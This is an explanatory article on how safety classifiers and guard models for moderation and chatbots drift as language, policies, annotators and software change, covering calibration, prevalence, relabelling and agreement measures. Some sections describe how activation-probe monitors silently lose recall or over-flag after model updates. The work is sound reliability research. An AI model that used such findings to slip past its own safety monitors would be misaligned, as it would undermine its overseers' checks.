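# Label drift and user feedback in content moderation and safety classifiers

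## How a safety classifier turns labels into decisions

Content moderation means deciding which posts, images, messages and accounts may stay on an online service, and what happens to the rest. Nobody can read everything on a large service, so software does most of the first sorting. A safety classifier is a model that scores how likely a piece of content is to break a written rule. Some classifiers score what users post on a social network, while others score what people type into an AI chatbot and what the chatbot answers. Both kinds depend on examples that a person, or now quite often another model, has labeled as violations or as harmless.

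Automated moderation is older than the current models. York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, trace it from spam filters and keyword lists, through software that recognises copies of known illegal files, to the 2020 pandemic, when the human workforce suddenly shrank and platforms relied on AI instead. Language models are now replacing the human reviewers who decide live cases. By June 2026 they had taken over about half of the review requests at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and the company wanted that share to reach 90% or more in some categories by the end of the year, according to Financial Times reporting cited by Wallace (2026) in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*.

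However, the same post may get a different label next year because words change meaning, companies rewrite their rules, and annotators disagree. Operators keep adjusting their systems in response, based partly on weak evidence such as clicks and complaints. Whether people can still explain and check a decision after these adjustments depends on where the labels enter the system.

### One post, from rule to action

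Before any software can score a comment, someone has to write a policy that defines what counts as a violation. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of small Polish-language classifiers whose policy has five categories. One of them, hate, covers attacks on groups and discrimination against them based on race, religion, gender, sexual orientation or nationality. Under this policy, a comment on a news story saying that people of a certain nationality should be thrown out of the country could be read as an attack on a group or as a crude opinion about immigration.

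Annotators have to choose a label for each training or test example. Wróbel and colleagues recruited more than 1,500 volunteers, who gave over 60,000 ratings to 6,885 texts. If 66% of the people who rated our comment called it hate, many projects would round this up to "yes". Wróbel and colleagues kept the fraction as the training target because they held that a model can learn from disagreement how ambiguous a text is.

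Write the content as x, its label as y and the classifier's score as s. Training adjusts the model to reduce a loss, in this case

loss = −[y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)].

When y = 1, the loss falls as s approaches 1. When y = 0.66, the loss is smallest at s = 0.66, so training pulls the score towards the share of annotators who would object. The score therefore predicts annotators' judgements, and it predicts harm only to the extent that those judgements and the policy behind them match actual harm. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that conventional classifiers have to infer the policy from what the labelled examples have in common, because they never receive the policy itself. If the company rewrites a rule, such a classifier keeps applying the old one until someone retrains it.

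Suppose a new comment of the same kind gets a score of 0.70. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes two systems, a model that predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and an enforcement system that determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a human review team. In the simplest arrangement, the operator sets two thresholds. It might remove everything above 0.95, send everything between 0.60 and 0.95 to review and leave the rest alone. The comment would then join the review queue. Meta orders its queue by the severity of the possible harm, how fast the content is spreading and how likely it is to be a violation. A reviewer then keeps the comment up or takes it down.

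When something goes wrong, the fault may lie in the policy, the labels, the score or the threshold, or outside the content classifier altogether. On October 17, 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes during a day of action. The two explanations Wallace reports did not concern the content of any post. Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting, and a day later pointed to its network security systems.

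### The same path around a chatbot

A guard model is a language model that serves as the safety classifier for another language model. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) calls a guard model's two tasks prompt classification and response classification. In prompt classification, the guard estimates P(y | x), the probability of a violation given the user's message x. In response classification, it estimates P(y | x, r), where r is the chatbot's answer. An operator has reason to run both, because an innocent-looking question can draw out a dangerous answer, and there is no need to block the chatbot's reply when it politely refuses a dangerous question.

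Since a language model produces words, the score has to come from the probabilities behind them. The instructions ask the guard to answer "safe" or "unsafe". For each of these words the model computes a raw number, z, and the score is

P(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / [exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe)].

The guard in *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), built for Bangla-language models, refuses a prompt if the probability of "unsafe" is at least 0.43. It sends any other prompt to review if the most probable class has a probability of 0.55 or less, and allows the rest. The researchers chose these thresholds on a development set of 348 examples, and kept a stricter refusal threshold of 0.35 for operators who want to catch more unsafe prompts.

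The labels often come from models too. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a dataset of more than 1.19 million examples. Several of the team's own language models voted on the labels for the unlabelled part, with a small set of hand-labelled examples as the reference. The mix of labels also affected the classifier's strictness. When the team doubled the share of safe examples, some borderline items went from unsafe to safe. The team therefore trained a strict and a loose version and marked items "controversial" when the two disagreed. The operator decides whether controversial items count as violations.

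OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a developer's written policy along with the content and reasons about how the policy applies, so developers can add a rule without retraining the model. OpenAI still needs labels, because it measures accuracy against a reference set of them. It also reported that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels could outperform the reasoning model, and that it used small, fast classifiers to choose which content its slower internal model would examine.

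### How often the classifier is wrong

Four counts describe a classifier's results at a given threshold: violations that it flags (true positives), harmless items that it flags (false positives), violations that it misses (false negatives) and harmless items that it leaves alone (true negatives). Precision is the share of flagged items that are violations. Recall is the share of violations that the classifier flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guard models, warns against reading precision alone, because a model can score well on it by flagging only a few obvious cases.

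Precision also depends on something outside the classifier, namely prevalence, the share of content (or of views of content) that breaks the policy. With recall R, false positive rate F and prevalence π,

precision = Rπ / [Rπ + F(1 − π)].

Take a classifier with a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.02, and give it 100,000 posts.

| | Prevalence 1% | Prevalence 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 1,000 | 200 |
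| Violations flagged | 900 | 180 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 1,980 | 1,996 |
| Precision | about 31% | about 8% |

The classifier is the same in both columns, but a reviewer who used to find about three violations in every ten flagged posts now finds fewer than one, and might well conclude that the classifier is broken.

Wróbel and colleagues tested several classifiers on 3,000 Polish prompts chosen at random from real traffic. Llama Guard 3 8B, a guard model from Meta, had a false positive rate of 9.3% and a precision of 13.6%. The researchers attribute such results to miscalibration on Polish text. The false positive rate is certainly high, but much of the low precision comes from the rarity of harmful prompts. If 2% of the prompts were harmful, a classifier with that false positive rate and perfect recall would still reach a precision of only 18%. The smallest of the researchers' own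 models had a precision of 77.7% and a false positive rate of 0.63%. Each model was judged against its own policy, so the gap partly reflects different definitions of harm.

Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases another. The first version of that small model flagged too many prompts that mentioned crime, so its developers corrected the threshold. Precision on the 3,000 prompts rose from 67.3% to 77.7%, while recall on a test set of almost entirely crime-related prompts fell from 70.2% to 55.7%. The threshold cannot quite explain the whole difference, although Wróbel and colleagues attribute all of it to that change. The area under the ROC curve, a measure of ranking quality that does not depend on the threshold, also fell on that test set, from 0.974 to 0.959.

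All these figures are calculated as if the test labels were correct. *GLiGuard* (2026) found that a notable portion of one guard's false positives were prompts about topics like covert poisoning or planned theft, which the benchmark had marked safe. Qwen3Guard's scores also depend on how the benchmark was labeled. On the ToxicChat benchmark, its largest version had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, times 100) of 68.9 when controversial items counted as unsafe and 82.8 when they counted as safe. On the Aegis benchmark, the scores were 91.4 and 76.0, respectively. The two benchmarks differ in what they count as unsafe, so no single setting suits both.

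Calibration concerns the scores themselves. A classifier is well calibrated if, of the items it scores 0.8, about 80% are violations. Researchers usually sort the predictions into bins by confidence, the probability the model gives to whichever answer it picks, and compute the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where bin b holds n_b of the N predictions. In 2024 Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on twelve datasets and found them overconfident. The best average error was 14.4% for prompts and 11.4% for responses. Newer models have improved on this somewhat: Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, report 8.75% for their own guard against 13.84% for Qwen3Guard.

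Poor calibration makes it harder for an operator to set thresholds. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a guard that outputs only a label with one that reasons first. The label-only guard had a calibration error of 4.3%, which a simple rescaling cut to 1.5%. The reasoning guard put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. With almost no scores in between, moving the threshold has little effect, and with false positives limited to 1%, that guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. Poor calibration also makes it harder to divide work between the guard and human reviewers. If a guard decides alone only when it is confident, as in a test in *UniGuard* (2026), a badly calibrated one can look accurate because it decides a few easy cases and sends the rest to expensive human review.

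### Three things that can change

A classifier learns from pairs of content x and label y, and the joint distribution of these pairs, P(x, y), can change after training in more than one way. One way is for the distribution of content, P(x), to change. During a football tournament, for example, posts about football fill the service, but each post would still get the same label as it would have before the tournament. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) calls this pure covariate drift when P(y | x) stays fixed. The classifier may do worse on the unfamiliar posts, but the old labels remain valid.

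Label shift is a change in P(y) while P(x | y) stays fixed. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses an example from medicine, where a disease can become more common while its symptoms stay the same. In moderation, a spam campaign may triple the number of scam posts, with each post still looking like last month's scams. The two columns of the table above differ by a label shift. Label shift leaves recall and the false positive rate unchanged, but it changes precision and breaks calibration. Suppose a classifier is well calibrated on data in which half the items are violations, and it gives a post a score of 0.80, or odds of 4 to 1. If only 1% of items are violations, Bayes' rule divides those odds by 99, and the true probability is about 4%.

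Concept drift is a change in P(y | x), the relation between content and its correct label. For example, a rule change may turn a permitted phrase into a violation. A classifier trained on the old examples then learns the wrong answer, and adding more of them will not help. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) points out that P(y | x) can also change under label shift. If people use the same ambiguous words both to joke and to make real threats, an increase in real threats makes any one instance more likely to be a threat. This is still label shift, because concept drift requires a change in the rule, the meaning of the words, or the standards of the people who judge them.

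Sources use these terms inconsistently. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a survey, uses "concept drift" for any change in P(x, y). Model-monitoring software often uses "label drift" for a change in the mix of labels. The check in Deepchecks' *Label Drift* compares the distribution of labels in two sets of tweets but does not test whether the same tweet would get the same label twice. NannyML's *Detecting Data Drift* calls a change in the mix "label shift". Here, label drift means a change over time in the label that the same item would receive, which makes it a form of concept drift. A monitor that tracks only the mix can miss label drift if as many items move into the violating class as move out. It can also miss label shift. According to Deepchecks' *Drift User Guide*, the default settings will not detect a rise in a rare class from 0.2% to 0.4%, a change that would raise the precision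 of the classifier in the table from about 8% to about 15%.

### Proxies, and where the next labels come from

Only fresh labels can show which of these changes has happened, and careful labels are scarce, slow to produce and expensive. For the 3,000 Polish prompts, two annotators judged each flagged text and a third resolved disagreements, and they repeated this under each model's policy. Because money and time were limited, nobody labelled the prompts that no classifier had flagged, so Wróbel and colleagues could not report recall. Recall is even harder to estimate when violations are rare. At a prevalence of 0.2%, a random sample of 10,000 posts contains about 20 violations, too few for a precise estimate.

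Operators therefore turn to proxies, which are easily collected signals that stand in for the harm or benefit they care about. Clicks, complaints and answers to one-question surveys are proxies that operators can collect in bulk without hiring annotators. The public site for Bielik Guard, for example, collects a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from people who try the model. But a thumbs-down may mean that the classifier flagged something harmless, missed something harmful, or merely annoyed the person. Meta's reviewers used to spend most of their time on content that users had reported. Meta found that much of this content was minor or clearly within the rules, and that many of the resulting decisions did little to improve its classifiers.

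Meta uses every reviewer's decision to train its technology, so each decision affects more than a single case. In the earlier example, the reviewer reads the comment that scored 0.70 as an opinion and leaves it up. The decision enters the training data as y = 0, although two thirds of the original annotators would have said hate. After retraining, similar comments score 0.55, which is below the review threshold. Unless a user reports one, no reviewer sees them and no new label can correct the first decision. Researchers call this condition selective labels, meaning that the system gets true labels only for the items it sent to review.

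When language models replace human reviewers, the models supply the answers. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (March 2026), Meta promises to deploy each model only if it outperforms existing methods in tests that compare its decisions with those of the most experienced reviewers. Meta reports that the models make 13% fewer mistakes than humans and find 10% more violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts Guardian interviews in which employees describe frequent wrongful removals and trouble with nuance, particularly outside English. Both accounts may be true, since average performance can improve while performance in some languages gets worse. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues), the co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions,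 ask for regular audits of actual performance. If the models' decisions become training data, as the reviewers' decisions did, the next classifier will learn the models' mistakes, and only people who label a separate sample will be able to notice them.

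## How language, rules and software updates change labels over time

Changes in language, rules and software can each make a correct label outdated, and each requires a different fix. An operator who confuses them may, for instance, pay for new posts when the existing ones need relabeling.

### Words that acquire a second meaning

"Gammon" is a kind of ham, and in recent years it has also become a political insult. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) uses the word to illustrate how hate speech changes. Suppose an annotator correctly marked a post about "that old gammon" as harmless before the insult existed. The classifier is trained on the text without its date, so the example teaches it to let the same words through today.

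Researchers usually study the effects of time by training a classifier on some posts and testing it on others, and the result depends heavily on how they divide the data. In a random split, they shuffle all the posts and set some aside for the test. If a new insult appears in March, the classifier learns it from some of the March posts and is then tested on others that contain it. A deployed classifier never has this advantage, because it classifies posts written after its training data ended. A time-ordered split, which trains on earlier posts and tests on later ones, is much closer to deployment.

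*No Time Like the Present* (Justen, Müller and Niemann, 2022) tested how the age of training data affects a moderation classifier, using 256,173 comments that readers sent to a large German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020. Moderators had checked every comment before publication and rejected 16,850. The researchers trained one classifier on comments from the first year and another on the same number of comments from the whole period, then tested both on comments from the last eight months. The first reached an F1 score of 0.590 (on a scale from 0 to 1) and the second 0.632. The gap was 0.038 in November 2019 and 0.117 in March 2020, when readers had begun to write about "corona" and "lockdown", words that were not in the first classifier's training data.

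Both classifiers got worse over the eight months, but this decline is hard to interpret. Justen and colleagues note that only about a third of the second classifier's training data came from the test period. They also balanced accepted and rejected comments across the whole dataset rather than within each month, so a change in the share of rejected comments could also have lowered F1. The gap between the classifiers is better evidence because both were tested on the same comments each month.

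In a second test, the researchers split the data into five blocks of four months each, trained a classifier on each block and tested it on the others. F1 fell by up to 0.31 when the test block came after the training block. It fell little or not at all when the test block came first, perhaps because later comments still contain much of the older vocabulary.

*Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Jin, Mu and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison of random and time-ordered splits on five datasets in four languages. Every split had the same share of abusive posts, so differences in prevalence don't affect the comparison. The F1 scores below are multiplied by 100 and come from fine-tuned language models of the BERT family.

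| Dataset | Time span | Random split | Time-ordered split |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tweets, racism and sexism | 33 months | 83.3 | 66.3 |
| Italian tweets, hate speech | 26 months | 74.9 | 65.1 |
| Spanish tweets, hate speech | 10 months | 73.4 | 72.7 |
| English tweets, general abuse | 10 days | 88.5 | 88.0 |
| Chinese posts, sexism | 8 years | 77.5 | 76.8 |

The Chinese dataset covers the longest period and lost less than one point, so time span alone cannot explain the losses. It was collected using general search terms such as "feminism". The search terms for the English racism and sexism dataset included an Australian cooking show, and most of the abusive tweets in the later part were about its contestants. Annotators who knew the show recognised attacks on a female contestant as sexist, but her name was not in the classifier's training data. The best classifier found 40% of the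 abusive tweets in the time-ordered test, compared with 84% in the random test.

Jin and colleagues attribute most of the decay to such changes of topic. But removing topic words from the data only reduced the loss from 12.9 points to 9.7, so either the removal was incomplete or something else also caused the decay. To the extent that they are right, the decay is covariate drift rather than label drift, and the classifier needed newer examples.

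Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, on posts from each year from 2017 to 2022. For most models, F1 fell on hateful posts and rose on harmless ones. For example, mT0-large's F1 fell from 0.50 to 0.38 on hateful posts and rose from 0.55 to 0.63 on harmless ones. The researchers suggest that the models rely on older associations between words and miss newer ones.

A fall in prevalence explains much of this pattern, however, since it lowers F1 on hateful posts just as it lowers precision. If R, F and π again stand for recall, false positive rate and prevalence, the F1 score on hateful posts is

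F1 = 2Rπ / [Rπ + F(1 − π) + π].

One of the weakest models, FLAN-T5-small, correctly identified no hateful posts in any year, yet its F1 on harmless posts rose from 0.67 to 0.83. A model that calls everything harmless would get exactly these scores if the share of hateful posts fell from about 50% to about 29%. If mT0-large's recall and false positive rate stay at their 2017 values and only the prevalence changes, the formula and its counterpart for harmless posts give F1 scores of 0.38 and 0.63 for 2022, the same as the measured scores. For GPT-4o, the calculation gives 0.63 and 0.78, while the measured scores were 0.60 and 0.74, so there also seems to be a modest decline that the change in prevalence doesn't explain.

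The second experiment in *Hatevolution* isolates the effect of vocabulary better. It uses 341 pairs of sentences that differ only in that a new word, such as "doomscrolling", replaces an older expression with the same meaning. Three annotators labelled the sentences as hateful or not. A model should give both sentences in a pair the same label, but 6 of the 20 models gave them different labels in more than 10% of the pairs. The worst model did so in 16%, and GPT-4o in 9%. These are model errors, since the correct label did not change, so an operator would have to retrain the model but could keep the existing labels.

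Words like "gammon" pose the opposite problem, because the word stays the same while its meaning changes. In November 2026, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues built a list of such words in *HALTT*. They started with 21,263 entries from nine collections of abusive terms and kept those that had both a neutral and a derogatory sense and that occurred in both old newspapers (1770–1964) and recent online posts (2001–2024). They then gave a language model the definitions without the words, so that it could not rely on the words' present reputation. This left 522 candidates. Two larger models judged these twice, once in the role of an early twentieth-century linguist and once in that of a modern one, and the researchers looked for words on which the judgments differed between the two roles. After a manual check, 19 words remained, including "snowflake", "ratchet" and "curry".

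The list is probably far from complete. Two runs of the same model agreed on about 20% of the words, and runs of different models on about 5%, so Franzese and colleagues pooled ten runs from each model. All 19 words moved from neutral to derogatory. The researchers attribute this to their sources, because newspapers seldom printed slurs. They also note that groups sometimes reclaim a slur and make it harmless again. They have not yet tested any classifier on the list.

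Still, this kind of label drift is awkward to repair because all 19 words keep their harmless sense. An operator who searched the training data for "snowflake" and marked every hit as an insult would mislabel the posts about the weather. Somebody has to read each post and decide which sense a reader would take from it now.

### Rules that change under a fixed text

In January 2025 Meta rewrote its hate speech policy, renamed it "Hateful Conduct" and began to allow allegations of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation. If an annotator in 2024 labelled a post calling gay people mentally ill as a violation, the label was correct then but is wrong under the new policy, even though the post's text and meaning have not changed.

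A classifier trained on the 2024 labels will keep flagging posts that only the repealed clause banned. The operator can't detect this error with the old test set, because its labels are also based on that clause. Suppose the classifier flags 1,000 posts, and 900 of them broke the old policy, including 90 that broke only the repealed clause. Its precision is 81% under the new policy, but the operator would still measure 90% with the old labels.

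Updates to guard models can also change the rules they apply. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) wanted to measure how changing only the underlying model affects a safety classifier. They excluded successive versions of Llama Guard because the list of hazards had changed along with the model. Evaluating two such versions against the same labels would penalize one of them for following its own policy.

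An operator can relabel the old examples, discard them or map them onto the new rules. The amount of relabelling depends on whether a rule was loosened or tightened. If the operator only loosens a rule, annotators need to reread only the old violations, because posts that were allowed before are still allowed. Tightening a rule leaves the old violations in place but means checking everything that used to be allowed. At the German newspaper, a looser policy would have meant rereading 16,850 rejected comments, and a stricter one 239,323 accepted comments, about fourteen times as many. A keyword search could reduce the number to reread but would miss abuse that avoids the obvious words.

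Mapping means converting old labels by a fixed rule, without rereading the content. It takes little work, but the old labels must be at least as detailed as the change requires. If annotators recorded which clause a post broke, the operator can find every violation that rested on the repealed clause alone and change its label. The German newspaper recorded only whether a comment was accepted or rejected, so nobody could convert its labels this way. Jin and colleagues had a related problem when they merged the labels "sexism" and "racism" into "abusive" and renamed "neither" as "non-abusive". A vicious insult with no sexist or racist content became "non-abusive", because the original annotators were never asked whether it was abusive in general.

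Discarding old labels is the simplest method. Justen and colleagues describe a sliding window, in which the operator regularly retrains the classifier on recent data and drops the oldest. This suits gradual changes in language, where old examples can do more harm than good. It works poorly for a new rule, because no recent examples follow the rule on the day it takes effect, and most of the old labels concern clauses that have not changed. It seems better to map old labels to the new rules where the records allow, relabel the posts that the mapping cannot settle, and discard only those that are too expensive to reread.

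Some guard models, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, take the written policy as input. Their operators still have to revise the reference labels after a rule change, or the tests will count correct decisions as mistakes.

### Software that rescores the same text

When one system's scores serve as labels for another, retraining the first system changes the labels without anyone rereading the texts. This happened on a large scale with Perspective API, a free service launched in 2017 by Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. It scored short texts from 0 to 1 for toxicity, which roughly means rudeness that drives people out of a discussion. At its peak it processed 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). Researchers used the scores to label datasets, remove toxic text from training data and grade finished language models.

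Jigsaw had good reason to retrain the model, since slurs and coded language keep changing. But users could not stay on an older version, and Jigsaw published no record of what had changed. It announced some updates in an online group but warned that it could not announce all of them. Two researchers who submitted the same sentence a year apart could get different scores without learning why.

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured how much Perspective's scores had changed. They used RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of about 100,000 sentences that researchers use to test whether language models produce toxic text. Its creators had scored the sentences with Perspective before September 2020, chosen 25,000 from each quarter of the scale, and split each sentence into a prompt and a continuation. In February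 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same texts with Perspective.

About 10,000 prompts that had scored above 0.5, and so counted as toxic, now scored below it, and only 232 moved the other way. Pozzobon and colleagues report a 49% fall in toxic prompts, but their counts, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give a fall of 46%. The change was greatest at the top of the scale. About 5,000 of the 25,000 full sentences that the creators had placed in the highest quarter stayed there.

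The new scores also reordered a public ranking. HELM, a benchmark that compares language models on many tests, kept the toxicity results each model received when it was added. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs of its 37 models in April 2023, the share of toxic outputs changed for 13 of them. This changed the ranks of 24 models, including some whose own scores had not changed. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place because its share of toxic outputs fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. The least toxic models hardly moved. HELM was then about six months old and already contained toxicity scores that were not comparable with each other.

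Changes to Perspective also affected published claims about safety methods. For one recent method of making language models less toxic, the average of the worst score per prompt fell from 33.2% to 23.6% on rescoring. If researchers had scored a competing method with the newer Perspective but copied the older figure for this one from the literature, their method would have looked almost ten points better by comparison without any real improvement. The rescoring doesn't show which version of Perspective was closer to human judgement, because it compares one set of scores with another. The later version may have been better, but researchers who had used the earlier scores as labels would still have needed to know about the change.

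Pozzobon and colleagues advised benchmark maintainers to rescore a fixed set of texts whenever they add a new model, and to rescore all older models if the scores on those texts have changed. This will soon be impossible with Perspective. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service and offers users no direct help with moving to another tool. It cites advances in AI, lower demand for a separate tool of this kind and Jigsaw's wish to work on other problems. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets, so researchers can still compare a new classifier with Perspective on those texts. For any other text, they will no longer be able to get a Perspective score or check a published one.

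The same could happen with other services. Hartmann and colleagues note that the model behind OpenAI's "omni-moderation-latest" may change. An operator who has set a threshold on its scores would benefit from regularly rescoring a fixed set of texts to check for changes.

### A classifier that nobody touched

An update can also make a classifier less accurate by changing the language model it relies on. In many safety classifiers, a language model turns the text into an embedding, a long list of numbers z, and a small classifier computes a weighted sum, w·z + b, and converts it into a probability. If a developer replaces the language model, the same text gets a different z, but w and b stay the same.

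Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated such a change in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They trained small classifiers on embeddings of news-site comments, half of them toxic, then added random noise to the embeddings of the test comments. At a noise level of about 0.02 per dimension, the area under the ROC curve (AUC) fell from around 0.85 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing, but average confidence only fell from 0.85 to 0.73. Confidence was above 0.8 for 72% of the wrong answers, and answers with 90% confidence were right 56% of the time.

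Confidence stayed high because the classifier computes it from the weighted sum's distance from zero. The noise ε adds w·ε to that sum, which can turn a clearly negative value into a clearly positive one. The answer is then wrong, but the sum is still far from zero, so confidence remains high. An operator who monitored only average confidence would see a mild dip.

The changes were larger than Sahoo and colleagues suggest. They describe noise of 0.02 as a turn of about one degree. But the noise applies to each of 896 dimensions, so its total length is 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60, which turns an embedding of length 1 by about 31 degrees. The experiment shows that confidence is a poor way to detect that a classifier has failed, but not that an ordinary update would make one fail.

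Shire and Kim tested how real updates to a language model affect probes, which are classifiers that read the model's internal activations while it processes a prompt. They set each threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the language model with a later public version without changing the probe or threshold. In 11 of 18 comparisons, the false positive rate at least doubled or at least halved. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUC never changed by more than 0.006, so the probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones about as well as before, but the update had moved the scores of both relative to the threshold.

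Most of these failures occurred when an instruction-tuned model replaced the base model it was built from, which is a bigger change than many routine updates. Ordinary version changes could also cause failures. When version 0.2 of Mistral-7B-Instruct replaced version 0.1, the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught fell from 74% to 37%, even though the prompts and their correct labels had not changed.

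The kind of update matters too. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested frozen probes in 2,520 combinations of model, task, layer, update and training sample. Quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory, reduced the AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports the same contrast for models fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests. Duan found much larger losses in ranking than Shire and Kim did, possibly because Duan counted probes at six depths of each model, whereas Shire and Kim's main results come from the depth where each probe had worked best.

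### Telling the causes apart on one dataset

An operator can separate these causes by keeping the texts fixed and changing one thing at a time. Suppose it has 1,000 comments from 2020, their original labels and scores, and that year's policy. It runs the comments through the current software and asks today's annotators to label them twice, once under the 2020 policy and once under the current one. The counts below are invented.

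| Comparison on the same 1,000 comments | What differs | Decisions or labels that change |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores and current scores, at the same threshold | Software | 60 |
| Original labels and today's labels, both under the 2020 policy | Language, or the annotators' own standards | 30 |
| Today's labels under the 2020 policy and under the current one | Rules | 50 |

If y(r, t) is the label that a comment receives under policy r from annotators at time t, the two comparisons of labels add up to the whole change:

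y(new, now) − y(old, then) = [y(new, now) − y(old, now)] + [y(old, now) − y(old, then)].

The first bracket is the effect of the rule change, and the second covers all changes in how people read the comments. The division is slightly arbitrary, because today's annotators can apply the old policy but the 2020 annotators cannot apply the new one. If a label changed only because a word's meaning and a rule changed together, the method counts that as an effect of the rules.

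To find out whether language caused the 30 changes in the second row, the operator can look at the affected comments. If most contain a word with a new sense, such as those in HALTT, language is the likely cause. If they are mostly borderline comments with ordinary vocabulary, the annotators have probably become stricter or more lenient. The 60 changes in the first row are label drift only if the scores serve as labels, as they did in RealToxicityPrompts. Otherwise the correct labels have not changed, and the operator has to adjust the threshold or retrain the classifier.

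The operator cannot use the old comments to test how the classifier handles new topics, because none of them mentions anything that happened after 2020. That test needs a sample of recent comments labelled under the current policy. If the classifier does well on the relabelled old comments but badly on the recent ones, it probably lacks examples of what people are writing about now, and relabelling the archive will not help.

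## How labels differ between annotators and within one annotator

Two annotators can label the same comment differently on the same day under the same policy, and one annotator can label it differently on a second reading. In the invented archive above, 30 of 1,000 labels changed though the policy did not. The operator can't call this drift without knowing how many labels would have changed if the comments had been relabeled within a week.

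### Four reasons for a different label

Suppose several annotators have to decide whether the comment "her sort should go back where they came from" is hate speech. One means to answer yes but clicks no, a slip she would correct if she noticed it. Another guesses because the policy doesn't make clear whether it covers a remark about one woman or only attacks on whole groups. Two others interpret the policy the same way but disagree about harm, as one finds the comment menacing and the other finds it merely rude. Each of them would probably give the same answer tomorrow. The last annotator used to let such comments pass but now marks them as hate speech because her standard has changed.

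Taking the majority label from more annotators corrects most slips, and clearer policy wording helps annotators who would otherwise guess, but neither does much when annotators disagree about what is harmful. Slips also matter more when violations are rare, as a classifier's false positives do. If 1% of posts are violations and an annotator mislabels 2% of all posts at random, about two thirds of the posts she marks as violations will not break the policy.

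Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, describe such causes with a model borrowed from survey research. The label that annotator i gives to item j on occasion t depends on

- μ_j, the reading of the item that people share
- δ_ij, the annotator's own interpretation of it
- β_j, how hard the item is for everyone
- ρ_i, the annotator's stable habits, such as missing sarcasm
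- σ_ijt, momentary causes such as distraction.

Slips count toward σ, disagreement about harm toward δ, and the effects of an unclear rule mostly toward β. The habits ρ_i do not vary with time, so accounting for a standard that shifts over several months would require another term.

Chew and colleagues applied the model to 500 pairs of sentences, for which four annotators had judged whether one sentence followed from the other. The odds that a label differed from the consensus were nine times higher for ambiguous items, although the researchers identified ambiguous items partly from the annotations themselves. When they instead counted a label as an error only if the same annotator rejected it two months later, errors varied greatly between annotators and hardly at all between items. The main source of error therefore depended on whether the researchers compared labels with the consensus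 or with the annotator's own later judgment.

For safety labels, *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) shows how an operator might find unclear rules in a policy. The researchers fitted a set of logical rules to each annotator's labels and compared it with rules fitted to reference labels. One annotator had misunderstood what to label. Another labeled a response unsafe when it only deflected the question, and the policy did not specify whether deflection was good enough. Better instructions would fix the misunderstanding, but settling how to label deflections requires amending the policy.

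### Measuring agreement

Inter-annotator agreement is how often different people give an item the same label. Intra-annotator agreement, or self-consistency, is how often one person gives an item the same label on two occasions. Either can be reported as a percentage, but two people who label nearly everything harmless will have a high percentage even if they disagree about which items are harmful.

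Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the share of items on which two sets of labels agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose Ana and Ben label the same 1,000 comments.

| | Ben: violation | Ben: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: violation | 40 | 30 |
| Ana: harmless | 30 | 900 |

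They agree on 940 comments, so p_o = 0.94. Each of them marks 7% as violations, so p_e = 0.07² + 0.93², or about 0.87. Kappa is therefore about 0.07 / 0.13 = 0.54, much lower than the raw agreement of 94%. Replacing the labels in the columns with Ana's own labels from a later date would measure her self-consistency.

If half of the comments had been violations and the two annotators had still agreed on 94%, p_e would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.88. So kappa can fall when violations become rarer, even if the annotators agree just as often. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) lists this sensitivity to unbalanced data among the standard criticisms of agreement measures.

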